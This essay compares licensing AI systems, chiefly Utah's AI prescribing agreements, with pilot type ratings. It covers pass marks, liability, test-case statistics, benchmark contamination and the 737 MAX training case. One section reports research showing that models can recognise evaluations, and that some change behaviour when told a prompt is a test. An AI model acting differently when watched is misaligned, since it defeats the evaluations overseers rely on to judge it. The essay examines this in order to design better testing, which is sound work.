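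Nolla Health's agreement goes furthest, because its software may diagnose acne and start treatment. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) calls this the first state-regulated path for an AI system to issue initial prescriptions, though doctors must still review every case. The software can prescribe only certain creams and gels, such as topical tretinoin. It must block or escalate any case in which the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Utah calls such rules hard stops and requires the company to build them as fixed rules that do not depend on the model's judgement.

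The newer agreements also have the pass marks that Doctronic's lacked.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew maintenance psychiatric drugs | Diagnose mild adult acne and prescribe topical drugs |
| Check before release | One doctor, originally for 250 patients in total, now for 250 prescriptions per drug group | One doctor, for 250 requests | Two doctors, for every prescription in the first stage |
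| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the 2025 contract | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
| Eventual sampling | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

The Utah Department of Commerce's terms for Legion allow at most four disagreements in 250 cases before it can leave its first phase, and then at most nine in the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall well short of that, although Legion's psychiatric renewals from a short list may be easier to agree on. Nolla needs a lower score for what seems a riskier task. This is probably defensible, because dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams for the same face, while a missed pregnancy is an error. Counting reasonable differences and errors separately is better than using a single agreement rate.

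Nolla must also report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the report immediately returns every decision to human review. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two of the state's large health systems, have signed on to the wider programme.

Utah moved from prescription renewals to first prescriptions in nine months. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had warned of such rapid expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She thought most of the drugs on Doctronic's list carried little risk, but she had seen approval of one AI use lead quickly to a much larger role than originally intended. Each agreement covers one named company, one described product and one set of tasks, so no company can expand on its own. The pressure to expand comes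 from the number of companies asking, with about 40 more proposals waiting when the AI office briefed the medical board.

### Three proposals for a standing licence

Utah negotiates each of these grants as a temporary exception. Several proposals would create a permanent route instead.

In 2025, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* licensing clinical AI roughly as states license clinicians. Bressman told Perrone that Utah had in effect already licensed a machine to practise medicine, even if nobody calls it that. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but he wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and sit examinations for years before practising alone.

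Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, writing in *JAMA* in 2026, proposed a licensing sequence for AI systems similar to that for airline pilots. An AI system would pass examinations, work under supervision for a period, and then receive a time-limited licence for a defined scope of practice.

The Cicero Institute, a free-market policy group in Texas, has drafted a model act, a template for state bills. The act uses a table that matches medical conditions with degrees of autonomy, so an AI system might treat one condition autonomously but only advise a doctor on another. It also includes a presumption in favour of authorization.

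Suppose a company wants its software to treat simple bladder infections. In Utah today, the company would negotiate a contract with the AI office and the licensing division. Under the plan from Bergman and colleagues, the software would have to pass its examinations and complete a supervised period before the company could offer the service. Under Cicero's act, the company would find bladder infections in the act's table and apply for the matching degree of autonomy, and the regulator would need a reason to refuse. Under Bressman and colleagues' approach, the state would treat the software more like a new practitioner than a new product.

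The main disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. The FAA puts it on the applicant, so a pilot doesn't get a type rating just because the examiner found no reason to deny it. Cicero's presumption shifts some of that burden to the state. A real argument for this is that refusing a safe system also harms people. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and a patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking her medicine.

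The argument works best where mistakes are mild and easy to reverse. A presumption in favour of software that prescribes acne cream does little harm if it turns out to be wrong. With blood thinners, the regulator might discover its reason to refuse only after patients had bled. Cicero's table could allow for this by setting low limits on autonomy for dangerous conditions, but then safety would depend mostly on whoever set those limits.

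Utah's officials have not settled on a long-term model. Their presentation to the medical board listed four possibilities. One was close to the medical proposals. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would police the system afterwards. The others were practice under a doctor's oversight, structured clinical trials, and monitoring across a system's whole life.

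### Would a doctor's licence fit better than a pilot's?

All these proposals borrow from medicine, but in the United States a state medical licence generally covers the whole of medicine. A dermatologist who delivered babies would not be breaking the licensing law, though she would risk a malpractice suit.

Hospitals set most of the narrower limits. A surgeon who joins a hospital applies for privileges, meaning permission to perform particular procedures there. A committee of doctors reviews her training and how many of those procedures she has done, and the hospital's governing board decides. Colleagues then review her early cases, and the hospital keeps monitoring her results and reconsiders her privileges every two or three years. She may have privileges for gallbladder surgery but not liver transplants, and another hospital would make its own decision about both.

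Medical licences and hospital privileges in some ways suit a general-purpose model better than a type rating does. Like a medical graduate, a model has studied nearly everything, whereas a pilot usually learns one aircraft at a time. A general licence could set minimum standards for the model, such as basic medical knowledge, honesty with patients and a willingness to escalate. Each hospital or clinic could then grant privileges to the system it uses, with its own records, tools and patients. The developer would not have to repeat the general examination for every clinic, and each clinic could check for itself whether the software can read its records.

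Hospitals can also enforce privileges. A surgeon cannot perform a liver transplant if the hospital won't give her an operating theatre and a team. A clinic can likewise withhold an AI system's ability to send certain prescriptions, which is more reliable than instructing it not to send them.

But a general medical licence relies on doctors to recognise their own limits. Most dermatologists, for example, don't need a rule to stop them from delivering babies. Regulators have little basis yet for trusting a model in the same way, and a general licence could lead patients to think that such trust was justified. Until regulators have better grounds for it, the aviation approach is safer because it permits only what the licence holder has shown it can do.

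A system of privileges also needs a hospital to run it. Doctronic offers its service directly to patients and employs or contracts the doctors who check it, so there is no independent hospital committee to review the software. Utah's AI office has been doing that job with volunteer reviewers. The office might do better to leave more of the work to health systems such as Intermountain, which have the patient records and already know how to review clinicians. A small clinic would find this much harder, and one that bought software to make up for a shortage of doctors might have nobody qualified to judge it.

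The best fit is probably a general licence that permits nothing by itself, combined with local privileges as narrow as type ratings. A state could add its own limits for dangerous drugs, much as the FAA requires a type rating for every jet no matter how much an airline trusts its pilots.

### Who would be liable

Utah's agreement protects Doctronic from action by the licensing division, but an injured patient may still sue. The company has also promised to cover any claims against the AI office and the division that arise from Doctronic's work. According to the state's published answers, every company in the programme must carry insurance for malpractice by AI or set aside its own money to cover it. Each prescription also goes out under the name and licence of a human physician.

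The AI office says that licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched", but in the Doctronic contract the licensing division agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber while relying on the software. This protection covers only doctors who do not deal directly with the patient, so a named prescriber who wants to protect her licence has a reason to avoid such contact. She could still face a malpractice suit.

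Patients may also find it hard to use the rights they have kept. Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Mello's concern that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. Jaiswal and colleagues found that the terms also cap damages and require individual arbitration. Utah now forbids companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability and lists clearer terms among the changes to the Doctronic pilot. Mello notes that courts have not yet worked out who pays when medical AI causes harm, mostly because nobody has brought such cases.

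A standing licence would not by itself settle who is liable for harm, since software cannot be sued and has no money to pay damages. If courts accepted Bressman and colleagues' comparison with clinicians, the organisation using the system would probably be liable for it, as a hospital is for a doctor it employs. The developer could face a separate claim for a defective product.

Under the plan from Bergman and colleagues, liability would probably shift over time. During the supervised period, the supervising doctors could be held liable along with the developer, because checking the software would be their job. After that, liability would fall mainly on the developer and the clinic. An injured patient could cite any treatment outside the software's defined scope as evidence of carelessness.

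Cicero's presumption would make liability matter more. If a state admits systems readily, it has to rely on companies' fear of being sued to prevent some of the harm that testing would otherwise have prevented. That is tolerable if the company is solvent and insured and patients can sue. If a state combined easy admission with immunity for anything done within the licence, neither regulators nor courts would have much control.

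Many states let a patient sue a hospital that carelessly granted privileges to an incompetent doctor, though Utah's legislature abolished that kind of claim in 2011. If clinics granted privileges to AI systems, the same reasoning could let a patient also sue a clinic that turned on software without checking it.

### Objections to licensing

Much of the cost of licensing is doctors' time. Two physicians must approve each of Nolla's early prescriptions for acne cream, which many people would otherwise get from one short appointment. A $4 renewal fee doesn't cover much review. Large companies can absorb the expense until the later phases, but small ones may not last that long. But software needs this scrutiny only at the start and after important changes, so a company can spread the cost over every later patient, whereas training a human doctor costs far more and produces only one doctor.

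Licensing by states also means up to 50 sets of rules. Utah's contract covers only Utah residents, and Doctronic has been in talks with Arizona and Wyoming. By contrast, one FAA pilot certificate is valid nationwide. States could reduce the duplication by accepting one another's test results, as they already do to some extent for doctors through a compact that speeds up licensing across state lines. A model act would also help if enough legislatures passed the same text. Some variety may be useful for now, because nobody knows which rules work and a mistake in Utah's rules affects only Utah and any states that copy them.

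Another worry is that doctors will use licensing to protect their incomes. Most medical board members are doctors, and they would be judging a cheaper competitor. North Carolina's dental board, run mainly by practising dentists, drove non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board had no automatic immunity from antitrust law. Utah's medical board had a plausible financial interest in stopping Doctronic. But the company that supplied the first safety data had a larger one, and reviewers' doubts about particular renewals deserve an answer whatever their motives. Published pass marks and evaluators paid by neither side would make both conflicts matter less.

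Some critics think the FDA already has authority over these systems, because software that diagnoses or treats disease can be a medical device under federal law. Congress exempted some programs that advise clinicians, but only if the clinician can review the reasons for the advice. When a system prescribes alone, there is no clinician to review them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, has urged Utah to suspend the renewal programmes until someone reviews their legality as well as their safety. Utah's officials reply that their agreements apply only to state rules on professional practice and don't affect the FDA's powers.

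They are right about the division of powers, but this does not show that Doctronic complies with federal law. FDA clearance and a state licence would also serve different purposes. The FDA could judge whether the product works as its maker claims, but it does not decide who may practise medicine in Utah or discipline those who do it badly. Aviation requires both an approved aircraft and a licensed pilot, and software that does a doctor's job may need both kinds of approval.

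## Testing competence before a grant

Utah's officials had to devise their own test for software that prescribes medication. An FAA examiner can test a pilot for a jet rating in a few hours. One training school's *B737-200 Initial Training Curriculum* sets aside two hours for the oral examination and three for the practical test in a simulator.

### The type-rating test

The same course gives the pilot 64 hours of ground school and 12 to 18 hours in the simulator before she is tested. If she holds a commercial certificate, the eCFR's *Additional aircraft ratings* also requires an instrument rating, which she may earn at the same time, and an instructor's endorsement that she is proficient at airline transport level. She usually does not need to take another written test. Applicants for the airline transport certificate do take one, and the examiner later questions them on the topics they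 got wrong, as the FAA's *Airman Certification Standards Companion Guide for Pilots* (2023) explains.

The FAA's *Airline Transport Pilot and Type Rating for Airplane Airman Certification Standards* (2019) divides the test into eight areas, from preflight preparation to parking, and each area into tasks. The 2024 edition keeps the same areas and tasks. Under the 2019 standard, the examiner must see almost every skill listed for a task but has to ask about only one item of knowledge and one risk.

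The test begins with an oral part, in which the pilot may have to explain the hydraulic system, work out whether the runway is long enough, or say which equipment can be out of order at departure. If she passes, she moves on to the flying part, where she must stay within 100 feet of her altitude and 10 knots of her speed in a steep turn. When the examiner fails an engine on takeoff, she must hold her heading within 5 degrees. She also flies an instrument approach by hand on one engine and lands without normal flaps, while the examiner adds distractions and new problems.

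A pilot fails the test if the examiner has to step in to keep the flight safe. She also fails if she consistently strays outside a tolerance or is slow to correct a deviation, though a brief deviation is not necessarily a failure. The eCFR's *Practical tests* also requires "sound judgment". If she fails one area, she fails the test, but she keeps credit for the areas she passed if she completes the rest within 60 days.

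### Simulators and supervised flying

A pilot can take nearly all of the test for a jet rating in an advanced simulator, but what she may do afterwards depends on her experience. Under the eCFR's *Use of a flight simulator and flight training device*, the simulator test is enough if, for example, she already has an unrestricted rating for another jet of the same class, or has 2,000 flight hours, including 500 in turbine airplanes of that class. If she meets none of the rule's experience conditions, she must either perform five tasks in the real airplane, including a takeoff and a landing, or accept a limitation on her certificate.

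The limitation bars her from acting as captain of that type. She can remove it without retaking the test by flying 25 hours in the real airplane, performing the captain's duties while a fully rated captain watches and signs for each flight.

The FAA accepts a simulator result on its own only from a pilot with a record of real flying. A new AI system has no such record. A refund agent could build one by handling real requests while an employee releases each payment, much like the first phase of Utah's prescription trial. Counting cases of each kind would be a better measure than twenty-five hours, because software might handle thousands of easy requests in that time and no hard ones.

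### Why a few hours are enough for a pilot

The examiner may see the pilot handle an engine failure on takeoff only once. By itself, one success is very weak evidence of how often she would succeed in a hundred attempts, but it is persuasive because examiners know what sort of pilots apply. Those without the training will probably press the wrong rudder pedal or let the speed decay, and those with it will probably cope, so a single attempt distinguishes them well.

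*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a passed test provides about an AI system. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Suppose a red-team exercise produces a failure in a faulty system 90% of the time and in an acceptable one 10% of the time. Passing it once cuts the odds that a system is faulty by a factor of nine. If the faulty system failed on one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one on one in 2,000, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to provide as much evidence.

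The examiner also assumes that a pilot's skills are related and change little from one day to the next. A pilot who can hold altitude through a steep turn has learned to scan her instruments, which she also does on every approach. If she can reason aloud about a failed generator, she can probably reason about a failed pump.

Nobody has comparable knowledge of which AI failures go together. Kaur suggests starting to acquire it by running the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and counting how often the test detects that ability. Laboratories routinely build such models, she writes, but almost none report the result. Without that figure, an evaluator can't tell whether a clean result means the system is sound or the test is weak.

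### Questions the model has already seen

Publishing the flight standard does little harm, because a pilot who knows that she will have to land on one engine still has to do it. But a language model may reproduce a memorized answer to a written question, because developers train models on vast amounts of web text, which can include published tests. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning and the other by having seen the answer key.

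Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured how much contamination inflates scores by comparing models' accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases with the same meaning. They first checked the method on 74 models trained with known amounts of leaked material. It detected more contamination in models trained on more leaked material, and none in a control model trained only on legitimate examples. Among 47 public models, contamination raised scores fairly uniformly, so it rarely changed which model ranked higher.

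A uniform boost to scores doesn't change how models rank, so a company can still use the test to choose between them. It is a problem for a regulator, though, because it can lift every applicant over a pass mark of 95%.

*Benchmark Contamination* points out that keeping the test private closes only one route to the answers, since an agent with internet access may find them during the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions leak more than hard ones written by specialists, so the hard questions provide most of the reliable information. But most of a billing agent's work is easy. Last week's real requests are a better source of test questions because a model trained earlier cannot have memorised them, although someone then has to work out the right answers.

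### Exams that do not resemble the job

Most tests of medical AI have resembled a pilot's written test more than a checkride. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) cites a review of 519 studies, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. It also cites research in which models that did well on fixed exam questions often failed to ask patients for necessary information.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) scored medical benchmarks against a long checklist. One benchmark, with 61,097 questions from licensing exams in several countries, got zero for realism and zero for evidence that its scores were related to clinical performance. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 scored 71% on exam questions but 28% on cases from real health records. GPT-4 is now old and its successors are far better, but a new model's high exam score still doesn't show how much lower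 it would score on real cases.

The examinations that Bergman and colleagues propose for clinical AI would therefore need to include patients who omit information and records that contradict each other. Even then, average accuracy would not be enough for a licence, which depends on reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that average accuracy measures what a system can do, whereas reliability is whether it does so dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions.

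### Models that recognise a test

A pilot knows when an examiner is on board and probably flies more carefully, but she can't fake a crosswind landing, and airlines also check her on ordinary flights. A model that behaves differently when tested is a more serious problem if the test is the main evidence for trusting it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families.

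This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted and act on it. The evidence on whether awareness of a test changes behaviour is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The bias fell greatly for almost all the models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

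Recognizing a test probably affects a model's conduct more than its skill. A model that cannot read a laboratory report still won't be able to when it notices a test, but one that usually skips a tedious check might perform it. The most direct remedy is to test the model on live requests, with a person holding back its actions until someone has graded them. Real customers give the model fewer artificial cues to detect.

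### How many clean cases

Suppose a system fails each case with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1−*p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how high *p* could be before a clean run became surprising, meaning that it had a chance of only 5%. The answer is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and it solves

(1−*p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1−*p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1−*p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

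| Clean cases | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance that a system failing 1 case in 1,000 has a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost none |

The first row is the pilot who handled one engine failure. On this arithmetic alone, she could still fail 19 times in 20, so nearly all of the examiner's confidence comes from what is already known about pilots. After 250 cases without a failure, the number in the first phase of Utah's pilot program, a system could still be failing more than once in 100.

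Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. Testing it for 20 classes of task takes about 60,000 if success in one class doesn't count towards another. Even then, a system that fails exactly once in 1,000 cases in every class has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, and a 64% chance of passing at least one. Reducing that 64% to 5% would take about 120,000 cases in total.

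Requiring a perfect run also rejects good systems. A system that fails only once in 10,000 cases would have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000. If the examiner plans from the start for about 4,700 cases and allows one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1 in 1,000, but the good system's chance of passing rises from 74% to 92%. Allowing one failure is close to how the FAA treats a brief deviation from altitude, though it would be wrong for an error that might kill someone.

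The 5% threshold is also a convention. Kaur instead bases the threshold on how harmful each kind of error would be. Suppose a regulator thinks deploying an unsafe system is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and initially considers the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It would need 9,204 cases without a failure to conclude that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

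Society must decide how low the failure rate has to be, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues by comparison with speed limits and with aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling would take about three billion runs without a failure. It proposes proving mathematically that most of a program works and sampling only the rest. If a proof covered 99% of cases, testing about 30 cases from the other 1% without a failure would be enough to show an overall rate below 1 in 1,000.

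Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model's judgement, but an engineer can verify that payment software rejects every refund above $50, whatever the model outputs. The examiner then doesn't need to test the model on a sample of large refunds.

### When the formula misleads

The formula requires independent cases. Test writers often produce many cases from one template, and a system that gets one right is likely to get the others right too. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m*−1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per template and *ρ* is how strongly their results correlate. With 25 cases per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 cases count as about 880 independent cases. Running 600 cases five times each shows whether the system is consistent, but it doesn't produce 3,000 independent cases.

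The test must also include each kind of case in the same proportion as the real job. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that developers often have test cases already, but in a different mix from the domain they want to cover. If one in ten real refund requests is fraudulent and the test contains none, an AI could score perfectly and still pay every fraudulent request. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure of wording, the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the real queries. Real attacks may look more like the benchmarks, but she knew of no large public collection of attacks to check this against.

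The result depends on graders noticing each failure. If they catch only half, 3,000 apparently clean cases show a failure rate below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. Graders are especially likely to miss errors that look plausible, such as a prescription renewed at last year's dose.

The examiner also has to fix the number of cases beforehand and count every attempt. A developer that can retake the test as often as it likes can pass by luck. A system that fails 1 in 1,000 cases has a better than even chance of at least one clean run of 3,000 cases within 14 attempts. A pilot who fails must get any further training she needs and an instructor's endorsement before trying again. After a failed test, a software developer should likewise have to explain what it changed, and its system should be tested on new cases.

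Finally, the result applies only to the system that took the test, which is why repeat checks matter.

### What testing costs

A pilot would need 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, to complete 3,000 three-hour checkrides. She would also get tired and learn as she went. A developer can test 3,000 identical copies of an AI system at once, and the results apply to every copy the developer later deploys unchanged.

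An examiner can also test software on the same kind of emergency hundreds of times, whereas no examiner could put a pilot through 300 engine failures on takeoff. If a dangerous drug interaction appears in one request out of 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three. The examiner can instead write 300 such cases and test them separately. If the system handles them all, its failure rate on those interactions is probably below 1%.

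*GardenBench* (2026) cites research showing that the cost of benchmarking leading models is rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. One set of nine benchmarks cost $40,000 to run once on nine models, and testing GPT-6 Astra on a single reasoning benchmark cost $26,000.

Expert graders may cost much more. If a doctor spent ten minutes on each of 60,000 cases, the grading would take 10,000 hours and cost $1.5 million at $150 an hour. A second reviewer would double that. The developer of a widely used product could afford it, but a clinic adapting a model for its own patients could not.

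Another AI model could grade the cases for far less money. *The MedPerturb Dataset* warns that this can compound biases and clinical mistakes, and a grader built on the same model as the system may miss the errors that the system makes. A reasonable compromise is to have the AI grade every case and doctors check a random sample, including cases that the AI passed. The examiner could use that sample to estimate how many failures the grader misses and correct the bound accordingly.

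### Where to set the pass mark

The FAA uses fixed tolerances. A pilot has to stay within 100 feet however well other applicants do, and she knows this before the test. Fixed standards suit AI tasks with a checkable answer, such as refunding the correct amount or never prescribing a drug the patient is allergic to. They are harder to write for a task like advising a worried customer.

The median human is an appealing alternative because the system is compared with the person it would replace. It is stricter than it sounds, since about half of all licensed practitioners would fall below it. It also requires people to take the same test. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) did not measure doctors' performance, so it could not compare the models' scores with those of clinicians. The comparison is expensive for rare errors, because doctors would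 also have to work through thousands of cases to show whether they fail once in 1,000.

An AI system that matched the median doctor's error rate could still do more damage before anyone noticed, because copies of one system make the same mistakes.

Utah's agreements instead measure how often a reviewing doctor agrees with the software. This is practical because the doctor is already checking the cases, but the doctor can be wrong. Suppose she makes the right yes-or-no decision 95% of the time. A perfect system would agree with her in only 95% of cases, and would usually fail the 98% threshold that Utah set for Legion Health. An equally accurate doctor who made independent mistakes would agree with her 90.5% of the time. In the clinical reasoning benchmark, doctors agreed least when judging how well an answer applied the evidence, so a high agreement threshold would be least meaningful there.

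Reviewers may also go along with an answer they have already seen, so they should record their own decision before looking at the software's. A panel should settle any disagreements.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, combines two kinds of pass mark, as Utah's agreement with Nolla Health does. An agent must pass every case that tests safety, the limits of its authority or when it should decline to act. On other cases, it must reach a threshold, such as 95%, measured against answers that experts have settled. The agent passes a case only if it succeeds on every one of several attempts, so an agent that is usually right can still fail. This seems the best scheme available, provided that the examiner also sets the number of safety cases, because a perfect score on 20 is compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%.

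## When pilots get credit for skill on another aircraft

If passing on one class of task earned an AI system credit on a similar class, it would need far fewer than 60,000 test cases to qualify for 20 classes. Pilots often get this kind of credit. A captain who flies one Airbus model can qualify on another in much less than the usual time, but only because regulators have compared the two aircraft and decided what she still has to learn.

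### How the FAA compares two aircraft

In the United States, a panel of FAA staff called a Flight Standardization Board makes the comparison. *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), an FAA advisory circular that replaced a 2013 version, sets out the procedure.

The applicant, usually the manufacturer, first names a base aircraft, which pilots already know, and a candidate aircraft, which is new or modified. The applicant then drafts a differences table listing each design feature or manoeuvre that has changed. For each change, the applicant records whether it affects how the aircraft flies and whether it alters a procedure, and proposes a level of training and a level of checking.

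| Level | Training | Suitable for | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or manual page | Differences that are obvious, or harmless if forgotten | None at the time |
| B | Lecture, video or computer course | Similar systems that the pilot must understand | Oral or written test |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces one system | Skill at a single system or task | Test on such a device |
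| D | Practice on a device that flies in real time | Several skills used together | Partial flight check |
| E | The most realistic simulators, or the aircraft | Major differences, usually in handling | Full flight check |

In the FAA's sample table, a tailskid that pilots must now inspect before flight is Level A. A speedbrake with variable positions is Level D because it changes both the handling and the procedure. The highest level in any row sets the minimum for the pair of aircraft, so a single high-level row can add simulator sessions to what would otherwise be a computer course.

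The board then tests the proposal. Pilots who regularly fly the base aircraft and have no training on the candidate fly selected manoeuvres in both. If they cope with the candidate, the two aircraft handle alike enough for Levels B to D; otherwise, the candidate gets Level E and a separate type rating. Next, test pilots take the proposed training and a flight check, then fly realistic airline flights with ordinary weather and air traffic control. The FAA requires these flights because a check samples a pilot's skill only "in a limited and highly structured environment". For smaller changes, the board can use a single, simpler test, and it can approve some, such as a higher passenger limit, by analysis alone.

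The applicant and the board agree before testing on what will count as a pass. A manufacturer that fails at one training level generally can't then try for a lower one, such as Level C after failing at Level D.

The board also rates each direction separately. In one of the FAA's examples, pilots moving from the first aircraft to the second need Level C training, while those moving the other way need only Level B. The base aircraft must be one that shows how much the design has changed over its whole life. Otherwise a manufacturer could compare each version only with the one before it and never face a full evaluation, even if the latest aircraft were very different from the original.

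### Aircraft designed to earn credit

Airbus built several of its airliners to handle alike. According to the Federal Register (2007), the FAA found that the A320, A330 and A340 handle similarly enough for practice in one to count towards a pilot's recency in another, although the A340 is several times heavier than the A320. But the FAA put the Boeing 767-400 at Level D relative to the 767-200, despite their shared name, because their cockpit displays and switch positions differ.

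Credit for skill on another aircraft can make training much shorter. Simaero's full *Airbus A330 Type Rating Training Course* takes about 36 days, and its full *Airbus A350 Type Rating Training Course* takes about 45. Its *Cross Crew* offers an A320 pilot a 10-day course for either aircraft. The full A330 course includes rest days, so the comparison isn't exact.

The A330 and A350 have a common type rating. In FAA terms, such a rating links two separately certified aircraft of the same make whose training differences don't exceed Level D. A pilot who is qualified and current on the A330 needs only eight days of differences training for the A350, without a full-flight simulator. AviationNews.eu's *The Common Type Rating is approved for A350 XWB and A330* puts the saving in training time at 65%, which implies an ordinary course of about 23 days.

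IATA, the airlines' trade association, calls such commonality a "strategic industrial choice". Airlines pay for it because pilots aren't flying passengers while they train. Regulators still require a comparison between the aircraft. *Operational Suitability Data (OSD) for the Airbus A320* (2015), from the European regulator EASA, also covers the A330 and A340. It makes the difference tables and skill tests mandatory, but not the suggested conversion course.

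### When an old habit causes a new error

Some skill carries over between quite different aircraft. *Learning About Cockpit Automation* describes an experiment in which pilots learned to use the navigation computer and autopilot in a small training airplane, then tried similar tasks with the automation of a popular jet transport. They completed 77% of the tasks on their first attempt, and a comparison with a control group suggested that they were applying principles they had learned in the small airplane. Skill carries over only partly, which is why credit usually shortens training instead of replacing it.

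Negative transfer is worse than missing knowledge, because the pilot does something that would have been right in the other aircraft. It is most likely when two cockpits look alike and call for similar actions that have very different results. PRISM's *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (2014), a safety briefing, compares it to switching keyboards and finding an important key in a new place.

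The briefing summarises a study by Beth Lyall and Christopher Wickens of pilots who flew two aircraft types from the same manufacturer. Airlines typically let such a pilot go up to three months without flying one of the types. Lyall and Wickens tested a worse case, in which a pilot flew only one type for six months and then had to fly the other without a refresher. They focused on the procedures most likely to cause trouble, such as engine failures and missed approaches, and used a looser statistical standard than usual to avoid overlooking errors. Even so, old habits harmed performance in only a small proportion of the procedures they sampled, though in more of them after the longer gap. Much of the trouble came from differences between the two types' procedures for an engine failure on takeoff, and the researchers recommended making those procedures the same.

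This is good evidence for giving credit between closely related aircraft, but it can't be extended to aircraft from different makers. In 2013, an Asiana captain with nearly 10,000 flight hours crashed a Boeing 777 at San Francisco after approaching too low and too slowly. He was still training on the 777 after about a decade on the Airbus A320, whose automatic throttle works differently, and investigators examined whether his training had prepared him for the change. Aviation Week's *Negative Habit Transfer, Part 2* warns that experienced pilots are especially prone to such errors because their habits are ingrained. Long experience on one aircraft therefore justifies giving a pilot credit, but also checking what she might do wrong on the new one.

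Credit can also weaken a pilot's judgement in ways that are hard to put in a table. In March 2009, the first officer of an Emirates A340 at Melbourne entered a takeoff weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The computer calculated speeds and engine power for a much lighter aircraft, neither pilot noticed, and the jet ran off the end of the runway before lifting off. Australian investigators, whose report PRISM reproduces in part, thought that flying several variants made it harder for crews to spot implausible takeoff figures, since a normal speed for one variant may be wrong for another. The guidance on flying mixed fleets had not covered this problem. Crews who fly only one type make the same mistake, so the mixed fleet was at most part of the cause.

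### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011, Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing responded by putting larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation, Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, to need no training above Level B for the MAX. Airlines would then not have to put thousands of pilots through a few simulators. Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. The committee estimated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under that contract alone.

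The 737 sits too low for the new engines to fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose was already high, engine thrust could now push it higher, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

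Boeing employees soon saw that MCAS could endanger the Level B goal. At a meeting in 2013, they worried that emphasizing that it was a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, a function the 737 already had.

The FAA office that would decide on training was sceptical of Boeing's case. In May 2015, it listed six new systems that might require more than Level B training, but MCAS was not among them. In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the stabilizer. Hours after senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The training office did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

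The FAA provisionally chose Level B in August 2016, after its test flights. In January 2017, Boeing asked the agency to remove MCAS from the differences tables. The approved computer course took about two hours.

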